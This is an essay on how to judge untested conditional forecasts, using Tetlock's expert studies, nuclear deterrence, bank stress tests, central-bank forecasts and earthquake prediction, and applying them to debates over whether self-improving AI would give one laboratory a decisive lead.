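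Prout's programme shows how a deadline can lead people to abandon a theory too early. A chemist who allowed it fifty years would have abandoned it in 1865, five years after Stas did, but its anomalies were explained only after 1910. Believers in fast takeoff can likewise argue that it is too early to abandon a theory dating from 1965 or 2008, and gradualists can argue the same for one dating from 2018.

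Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused grading a programme with telling people what to do. He held that someone may rationally stick to a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, because it is rational to play a risky game. But she must not deceive herself about the risk or deny the programme's poor public record. He added that this gives her less freedom than it seems to, because editors should refuse papers that merely reassert the position or explain away each new difficulty, and foundations should refuse to fund them.

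An editor who means to refuse papers defending a failing theory has to decide which year to start, and this raises Feyerabend's question again. Lakatos conceded in a footnote that such decisions need common sense and that people should be able to appeal against them. So Feyerabend was right that the standard, like Bayes' rule, doesn't specify when to give up a theory. But a grader can still use Lakatos's distinction by recording when each repair was made, what it predicted and what happened, without deciding when anyone should stop believing the theory.

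Prout's case is also weaker support for endless patience than it first appears. According to Lakatos, the solution came as a by-product of work in a distant programme, not from the people still trying to purify chlorine. If a foundation had stopped paying them in 1870, chemists might still have learned the answer about when they did.

His advice to foundations doesn't transfer easily to AI. He was asking which programmes produce knowledge, whereas a government may want to study a takeoff because it would be so dangerous, even if it considers one unlikely. A low grade for the theory is a reason to lower its probability, but a five per cent chance of catastrophe may still justify funding research.

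### How experts excuse their forecasts

Lakatos assumed that people would keep an honest record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts do, in a study that ran for almost twenty years, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most had doctorates, and they averaged twelve years of experience. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. The experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

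Tetlock found that forecasters' field and experience made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. "Foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere. He took both names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

After the deadlines had passed, Tetlock asked the experts how far they agreed with statements about their forecasts, including that the conditions behind the forecast had not been met, that the predicted outcome had almost happened, and that only the timing was off. Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with these statements more than experts whose forecasts had come true, and hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

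Many of the experts said that their own forecast had been a near miss and shouldn't count against them, but almost none made this excuse for others who had been wrong about the same kind of thing. In 1995, for example, Quebec voted against separating from Canada by about one percentage point. A forecaster who had expected Canada to break up could fairly call that a near miss, but then someone who had expected it to stay together should have admitted to being nearly wrong.

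Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period. They said that irreversible trends were at work and that the shape of the distant future was clear, even if particular events were not. Collins notes that these hedgehogs held such different political views that only a few of them could be right about those trends. Believers in a decisive lead and believers in a gradual takeoff can also both ask for more time, but at least one group will be wrong.

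Other experts in Tetlock's study said that they had made the right mistake, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. People who warn about AI can reasonably say this too. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for this defense, and the experts who relied on one big idea still did worse than those who drew on many.

People say "the conditions were not met" mainly when they have been wrong, but honest forecasters would do the same, so the pattern does not show that it is usually a bad excuse. Imagine 100 conditional forecasts, of which 70 have their condition met. The predicted outcome follows in 80 per cent of those cases and in 20 per cent of the other 30, so 62 forecasts seem right and 38 seem wrong. The condition was unmet in 24 of the 38 (63 per cent) but in only 6 of the 62 (about 10 per cent). If every forecaster told the truth, those who seemed wrong would cite an unmet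 condition more than six times as often as those who seemed right.

Those six forecasters are a better test of honesty. Their predicted outcomes occurred but their conditions did not, so their bets were called off and they deserve no credit. A forecaster who admits this is entitled to use the same rule when it spares her blame.

### Reputational bets

Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds, using what he called reputational bets. Before the event, each expert said how confident she was in her view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. Bayes' rule uses these three numbers to calculate how confident she should be after the event. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked for her confidence again and compared the actual change with the calculated one.

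Having chosen the likelihoods herself, she will find it hard to claim later that the event was irrelevant. She can still claim that the conditions were not met, so the bet should spell them out.

Suppose an expert is 80 per cent confident in the theory that the start of self-improvement gives one project a decisive lead. She thinks the probability of such a lead within two years of the start is 0.8 if her theory is true and 0.1 if the rival theory is true. Self-improvement starts, two years pass, and no project has a decisive lead. She should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 0.2/0.9, which lowers her confidence from 80 to 47 per cent.

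According to Collins, after a surprising result foxes moved about 59 per cent of the distance Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs moved 19 per cent. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. In the example, a typical fox would end at 0.61 and a typical hedgehog at 0.74. The difference grows with each surprise. After three independent surprises of the same strength, an expert who followed Bayes' rule would be at 0.04, the fox at 0.24 and the hedgehog at 0.60.

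Most experts also left rival views out of their original forecasts. The expert in the example gives a lead a 0.8 chance if her own theory is right and a 0.1 chance if the rival view is right. She is only 80 per cent sure of her theory, so her forecast should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Tetlock found that experts nearly always announced the equivalent of 0.8, as if their own view were certain. Many of them also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had. An expert who misremembers her forecast as a success sees no reason to change her mind, and only a written record can correct her.

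Christiano made half of a reputational bet before the Olympiad, when he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. The other half is to ask him what that probability is now. Tetlock also co-wrote *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (listed in Tetlock 2025), which came out of the eight-week project in which sceptics and worried forecasters looked for events that would change their minds.

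### Whether conditional forecasters deserve better

The economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs with an argument relevant to theories of AI takeoff. He suggested that they understand causes deeply and so do well at conditional forecasts, which Tetlock's questions didn't measure. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner called this a reasonable idea that is very hard to test. If an expert forecasts the effects of a policy, someone must first decide whether the government adopted that policy exactly as the expert meant it. If the government adopted something close and the result differed from the forecast, the expert can always insist that the condition was not met.

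Gardner and Tetlock also had reasons to doubt Cochrane. The usual conditions are changes of policy or regime, and they knew of almost no evidence that experts are better or worse at forecasting these changes than at forecasting the results. They had considerable evidence that experts get worse as they combine more events into one story. For example, people often think that a dam collapse in California that drowns many people is more likely than a mass drowning there from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

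Tetlock saw the effect in an exercise on the future of Canada. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios with different election and referendum results and economic conditions, and the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Foxes did worst, with a total of 2.09, perhaps because they find it easy to imagine how each scenario could come true. After they scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

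Anyone who repairs a theory by adding routes to the same result risks making that result seem too likely. A believer in fast takeoff can describe a lead that comes from a secret breakthrough, from a huge computing budget, or from an AI that finds a more efficient way to use the chips it has. Each route sounds plausible, so she may give each one 30 per cent. If only one of them can happen first, the total is 90 per cent, which leaves little room for a world in which nobody gets a lead. Gradualists can make the same mistake by listing ways for improvements to leak.

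Hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the forecasts that correctly call a dramatic change, although they also raise many false alarms. Their errors partly cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. So a debate can benefit from stubborn people on both sides even if few of them are reliable alone.

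### When the unmet condition is a good defence

An excuse can be both convenient and correct. An engineer who warned of a flood if the dam broke is right to point out that the dam is still standing, even if saying so suits her. The test is whether she could have given this excuse before she knew the result, and whether she would accept it from someone else.

The condition therefore has to be in the original forecast. Yudkowsky's forecast of a vast increase included one, but his forecast of a fast local increase "at some point" did not, and nobody can add one now.

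Someone other than the forecaster must also be able to see that the condition is unmet. This is easy if the condition is a closed loop, since every leading laboratory still employs and needs researchers. It is much harder if the condition is a doubling of the pace of progress, because readers of the same METR report disagree about whether Anthropic has reached it. A supporter of fast takeoff who relies on the closed loop has a sound defence today, as long as she doesn't switch to the lower threshold when a laboratory pulls ahead.

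The defence covers only the conditional claim, and not anything that her theory implied about when self-improvement would start.

A forecaster also has to apply the condition to evidence that supports her theory. If she counts rapid progress before the trigger in her favour, as Yudkowsky did with AlphaGo Zero, she can't dismiss slow progress on the grounds that self-improvement has not begun.

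## How nuclear strategy, finance and seismology grade untested conditionals

Governments have long had to plan for other events that are rare or have never happened. Military planners ask what would follow a nuclear strike, bank supervisors ask what a severe recession would do to banks, and engineers ask how strongly the ground will shake in the next great earthquake. They can't wait for the event before judging their theories, so they grade something other than the outcome.

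### What would follow a first nuclear strike

Theories of nuclear escalation describe what would happen after one nuclear-armed state used a nuclear weapon against another. This has never happened. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons. Governments fear what would follow a strike, so a frightening forecast helps prevent the strike that would test it.

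The strategist Herman Kahn described escalation in 1965 as a ladder of 44 steps, with many places where the two sides could stop. Desmond Ball, another strategist, argued in 1981 that a nuclear war would be very hard to control, partly because attacks would soon damage the communications leaders need to stop it. Part of Ball's argument is testable without a war. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in July 1962, the electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. So a nuclear war would probably damage communications, but the explosion could not show what a leader who had lost contact with the enemy would do.

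Scholars mostly study crises in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. In 2013 the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force a rival to do something. States with nuclear weapons got their way about a fifth of the time, and states without them about a third. In the same year Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Both results can be true, because the first study compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't, while Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, so he had fewer than 52 independent cases.

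Counting public threats can understate how often states get what they want from rivals. Suppose 100 states each want something from a rival. Sixty are so strong that the rival gives way before they make a public threat. The other 40 make public threats, and eight succeed. A researcher who counts only public threats finds a success rate of 20 per cent, although the rivals gave way in 68 of the 100 cases. Even a perfect study of threats would show only how states behave before a first strike.

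Near misses come closer to meeting the condition. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An accidental war requires a false alarm, officers who believe it, and a leader who orders a launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious false alarm occurs every five years and officers believe one in ten. If leaders would then launch half the time, the chance of an accidental war is 1 per cent a year. If they would launch one time in a hundred, it is 0.02 per cent. There have been a fair number of false alarms and a few decisions by officers, but no case of a leader who believed that a nuclear attack had begun, so the estimate in this example can vary fiftyfold.

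According to deterrence theory, nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other because each could inflict terrible damage in retaliation. Its supporters often point out that no nuclear war has happened since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent if deterrence is robust and 1 per cent if it is fragile. The probability of seventy-seven years without nuclear war is then 0.93 if deterrence is robust and 0.46 if it is fragile. Someone who began with even odds should now assign a probability of about 0.67 to deterrence being robust, so the record gives that view some support but falls well short of confirming it.

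Peace between the great powers does not favour deterrence over a theory that predicts peace equally well for another reason. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the great powers would have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons. If his theory and deterrence both put the yearly chance of war at 0.1 per cent, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

All these calculations are about whether a first strike will come, so they don't show whether a war would stay limited after one. Leaders may have kept the peace because they believed any nuclear war would get out of control, but that belief could be wrong.

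### Bank stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose in it. A bank passes if it would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The American scenario usually has unemployment rising to about 10 per cent. Since the Second World War, US unemployment has reached that level only in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020.

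Supervisors can learn a good deal about a bank's loan-loss model without a severe recession. They can check whether the bank's records describe its loans correctly, and run the model on a past recession to see whether it reproduces the losses. They can also compare its forecasts with losses in a mild downturn, or in a town where a large employer has closed.

But a mild downturn may be a poor guide to a severe one. Suppose a family buys a $100,000 house with an $80,000 loan and then loses its income. If house prices have fallen by 10 per cent, the family can sell for $90,000 and repay the bank in full. If they have fallen by 30 per cent, the sale raises $70,000 and the bank may lose $10,000. A supervisor who had seen only small price falls would have recorded almost no losses and might wrongly conclude that such loans were safe.

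Supervisors have also tested banks against the wrong condition, and even a perfect forecast of a recession's effects can miss a danger that comes from somewhere else. Ireland's two largest banks passed European supervisors' stress test in July 2010, but by the end of November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It had not yet come under the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, but the test might not have helped, because its recent recession scenarios had assumed very low interest rates.

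The condition occurred in an unexpected form in 2020, when American unemployment rose to almost 15 per cent during the Covid-19 pandemic, well above the level in the scenario. Banks lost much less than supervisors would have expected from such a figure, but the government had sent huge sums to households and companies. The stress-test models could therefore have been right about a recession without that help. Grading them requires an estimate of what banks would have lost if the government had not intervened.

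### Forecasts that assumed a different interest rate

Economists have worked out how to make this kind of correction to central bank forecasts, whose conditions regularly fail. Staff at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England used to forecast growth and inflation by assuming a particular path for their bank's interest rate, often no change. They did so partly to avoid predicting the decisions of the officials they worked for.

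Earlier graders mostly ignored the condition and compared the forecast with what happened. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, show why this can be unfair and how to correct it. Suppose a central bank forecasts 3 per cent growth if its interest rate stays at 4 per cent. But it expects to raise the rate to 5 per cent, which it believes would reduce growth by half a point, so it expects 2.5 per cent growth. If growth turns out to be 2.2 per cent, the apparent error is 0.8 points, but 0.5 of that comes from the condition and only 0.3 is the bank's mistake.

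An outsider knows neither the rate the bank expected nor how much it thought a rise would matter. Faust and Wright estimate these from a long series of forecasts, using an equation of this form:

forecast − outcome = γx + β(assumed rate − expected rate) + chance error

Here x stands for facts the bank knew when it made the forecast, and β for the effect of the assumed interest rate. (The full version has a separate β for each quarter.) If the bank used its information well, γ is zero, because nobody could have predicted the remaining errors from those facts.

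One version of the test takes the expected rate from financial markets, assuming that the bank and the traders expected the same thing. Another uses the rate that followed. In this second version, a grader could confuse two effects of an unexpected boom, which raises growth and may also lead the bank to raise its rate. To avoid this, Faust and Wright use only the part of the rate change that people could have predicted when the bank made its forecast.

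Faust and Wright applied the tests to 85 forecasts by the Federal Reserve and 22 by the Bank of England. When they relied on market expectations, they found evidence that both banks had used information poorly, and some of it was stronger than in a test that ignored the condition. Allowing for a failed condition can therefore hurt a forecaster as well as help her, because it removes some of the noise that hides her mistakes. When Faust and Wright dropped the assumption about markets, they still found some evidence against the Federal Reserve's short-term growth forecasts but none against the Bank of England's, though a test on only 22 forecasts could easily have missed a real fault. In the version published in 2008, they warn that bad forecasting may go undetected for longer when banks publish conditional forecasts than when banks forecast what they expect.

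A conditional forecast can also look implausible before it is tested. Faust and Wright report a criticism of the Bank of England's forecasts, which assumed an unchanged interest rate but usually showed inflation returning to its target within about two years. If those forecasts were right, the bank would hardly ever have needed to change its rate, but it changed the rate often.

If the forecaster has kept the model behind the forecast, a grader can rerun it with the condition that actually occurred. *Evaluating conditional forecasts from vector autoregressions* describes such a test, in which economists give a model the actual later path of one variable, such as the interest rate, and compare its forecast of another, such as inflation, with what happened. A grader can't do this for a forecast that rests on unwritten judgement.

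### Earthquakes that came late or in another place

Seismologists forecast earthquakes, and they also forecast what will follow if one occurs. People often confuse these two kinds of forecast, and the best-known failures are of the first kind.

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, forecast the next one for the beginning of 1988, give or take 5.2 years, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that it would come before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction approved by the official American evaluation council.

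The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Bakun and Lindh's model allowed for an occasional early earthquake, if another shock set it off, but not a late one, so the delay refuted the model as well as the predicted date.

The forecasters got a narrow range by leaving the 1934 earthquake out when they calculated the date, because it came about ten years too soon for a regular pattern. The gaps between all six earthquakes were roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Treating these as five draws from a normal distribution gives a 95 per cent range for the next gap of almost nothing to nearly 44 years. That range would have extended to about 2010 and included the actual earthquake, but it would have been of little use to anyone planning an experiment.

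The 2004 Parkfield earthquake came too late to confirm Bakun and Lindh's forecast. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it also differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described, and that an earthquake like it was to be expected under a simple rival hypothesis. They add that several parts of the prediction were too vague.

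Despite the long delay, the experiment did test a conditional claim. Bakun and Lindh thought the ground should move slightly before a large shock, though they weren't sure how much or when. Scientists had surrounded the fault with instruments to detect this movement. The instruments were still there when the earthquake came in 2004, and they recorded no obvious warning signs.

Japan's government spent decades preparing for a great earthquake in the Tokai region, on the southern coast. Its hazard maps rated Tokai and the neighbouring Tonankai and Nankai regions the most dangerous in the country. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in the northeast, and the tsunami went over sea walls 10 metres high. More than 19,000 people died or went missing (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012, *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*). The mapmakers had put the chance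 of such strong shaking in Tohoku at less than 0.1 per cent in 30 years.

This disaster counted heavily against the method behind the maps, which had rated Tohoku as relatively safe, but it did not refute the forecast for Tokai, where a great earthquake could still come. Stein and colleagues also quote Geller's earlier observation that every Japanese earthquake that had killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck a place rated as relatively safe. In *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (Geller, 2011), he called on Japan to stop using these methods and to scrap its system for predicting the Tokai earthquake.

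The mapmakers had given a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off part of the Tohoku coast a 99 per cent chance of happening within 30 years. The earthquake that struck in 2011 released about 150 times as much energy. The mapmakers had assumed that segments of the undersea trench would break separately, but five broke together.

One of the assumptions behind the maps had already failed. In 1980 researchers noticed that magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to occur only where young crust was sliding quickly under another plate. The trench off Sumatra could produce a magnitude 8 earthquake at most under that rule, but it produced a 9.3 in December 2004. Other researchers then showed that the pattern disappeared in better data, but the Japanese maps didn't yet fully reflect this in 2011. Anyone who had graded the rule separately would have had more than six years' warning that the rating for Tohoku might be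 too low.

### Counting earthquakes around the Pacific

According to the seismic-gap theory, a large earthquake relieves the stress on a section of a fault, which is then fairly safe until the stress builds up again. The idea that an earthquake is "due" comes from this theory. In 1979 a group of seismologists used it to map the dangerous and safe sections of the Pacific Rim. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared this forecast with the more than 40 large earthquakes of the following decade and rejected it. Places with recent earthquakes had been more dangerous than usual, and the zones mapped as dangerous had stayed relatively quiet.

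Supporters of the theory objected that the original forecast covered only earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, while Kagan and Jackson had counted everything from 7.0. *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes* (Rong, Jackson and Kagan, 2003) repeated the test with both thresholds and twenty years of data. Earthquakes of at least 7.0 had struck about 48 per cent of the zones with medium or low ratings. If the 17 zones rated most dangerous were one and a half times as likely to have one, about 12 of them should have done so. Only four or five did, depending on the earthquake catalogue. The chance of so few was about 3 in 10,000. With the supporters' threshold of 7.5 it was about 2 per cent, so the theory did badly either way.

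In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) tested a revised forecast that gave explicit probabilities. It failed at least one of their two main tests at every magnitude threshold they tried, so defenders of the theory can't explain away the result by choosing a threshold afterwards.

Rong and colleagues could reach a firm conclusion because they tested the theory across the whole Pacific Rim, whereas California alone has too few large earthquakes. They suggest that if the theory fails around the Pacific, anyone who applies it to a smaller region needs to explain why it should work there. Many seismologists still continued to use the theory. By 2011, Jackson and Kagan considered its simple versions untenable and thought that nobody had yet stated the modified versions precisely enough to test rigorously.

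### What follows an earthquake

Aftershock forecasts are conditional, and they have done much better. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Puerto Rico in January 2020, the US Geological Survey published the chances of further earthquakes over the next day, week, month and year, and kept a record of each forecast. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues, 2022) found that these forecasts performed well overall during the first year.

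A much larger test in California shows the difference between the two kinds of forecast. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, graded 51,625 next-day forecasts that computer models issued between 2007 and 2018. Every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began. But in the two weeks after most of the major events they examined, more than 80 per cent of the models were consistent with the daily number of earthquakes. After the largest earthquake, of magnitude 7.2, the forecasts stayed too low for two more days before some models caught up.

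Seismologists can be poor at forecasting when an earthquake will come and still be good at forecasting its aftershocks. This weakens the case for ignoring someone's conditional forecasts about AI because her dates were wrong. But aftershock forecasters can use statistics from thousands of earlier earthquakes. *Aftershock forecasting* (Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts based on the physics of stress sometimes match statistical forecasts but don't yet beat them. Forecasters of the first self-improving AI have no such statistics and must rely on theory.

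### Testing centres

Seismologists argued for decades about whether anyone could predict earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, describe how a public debate in 1999 helped move the field from yes-or-no claims towards testable probabilities. In 2007 scientists in California started the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, report that it had grown to four testing centres, which together were testing more than 400 models and model versions.

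Before a test begins, the participants agree on the region, the period, the data source and the scoring method. Forecasters then submit a complete forecast, or a program that produces one daily without their help. Neither they nor the testers may reinterpret the data afterwards. These rules prevent most of the arguments that followed the 1979 seismic-gap forecast.

The centres found, unexpectedly, that the locations of many small past earthquakes predicted where larger ones would strike in the next five to ten years better than many forecasts based on fault maps. In Italy, some newer models of ground shaking strength did no better than older ones, although they were built with more data.

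Forecasts that cover 50 years remain hard to test. A model fails as soon as an earthquake it ruled out happens, but strictly speaking nobody can declare the forecast a success until the 50 years are over. Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest testing the forecast's components in the meantime.

### Applying the methods to a trigger that comes once

Graders can test the components of the AI forecast separately, for example by measuring how quickly techniques spread between laboratories. The Japanese maps show the danger of then combining the results. If each of five segments has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in a given period, the chance of all five breaking is 1 in 100,000 if they break independently, but 1 in 10 if they always break together. The start of self-improvement might likewise change several components at once. A laboratory whose research suddenly sped up might also become more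 secretive and buy more chips, so earlier estimates for each component could all be wrong in the same direction.

Graders can already study smaller versions of the trigger. Whenever a laboratory finds a method that speeds up its research, they can record the size of the speed-up, how far the laboratory pulled ahead and how long its rivals took to catch up. Twenty such episodes would give a rough relationship between speed-ups and leads. The small earthquakes of California suggest that this approach can work. It could fail if self-improvement has a threshold, as in the mortgage example, where losses began only after prices had fallen below a certain level. Twenty speed-ups of 10 to 100 per cent might then be a poor guide to the effect of one of 1,000 per cent.

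Graders could also look for similar triggers elsewhere, as Rong and colleagues did when they moved from California to the whole Pacific. Graders might collect cases in which one team was first with an important technology and count how often it gained a lasting lead. Someone who expects AI to be an exception would then have to explain why. Yudkowsky's explanation is that earlier technologies didn't improve themselves, so those cases can't show whether self-improvement would make AI an exception.

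If self-improvement starts under conditions that the forecaster didn't expect, she may reasonably ask for a correction. Faust and Wright could estimate the size of their correction from dozens of forecasts, and they assumed that each forecast's interest rate was fairly close to the one the bank expected. A forecaster with a single case could choose whatever correction saved her forecast. She can prevent this by giving the corrected figures beforehand. She might put the chance of a decisive lead at 80 per cent if governments don't intervene, 50 per cent if they make laboratories share their safety research, and 20 per cent if they limit the leader's supply of chips. If laboratories have to share and no lead appears, her quadratic loss is 0.25 instead of the 0.64 it would have been without the correction, so she can't claim that sharing explains the whole failure. This works only for changes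 she thought of in advance, and a supervisor before 2020 would probably not have listed a pandemic with huge payments to households.

A testing centre for AI could hold these forecasts and have forecasters update them each month, much as the Californian models took in new earthquakes every day. Each month, a forecaster would register her probability of a decisive lead if self-improvement began that month. The record would show whether she changed her mind before or after the evidence arrived. The centre would also need a source of data that the companies couldn't withdraw, since much of the best evidence about their progress is now secret. If self-improvement began even once, the result would separate a forecast of 80 per cent from one of 10 per cent fairly well, because a lead would be eight times as likely under the first. It would barely separate 80 per cent from 60, because a lead would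 be only a third more likely. Seismologists can settle differences of that size by waiting for more earthquakes, but if self-improvement starts only once, only one of the monthly forecasts will ever be scored.
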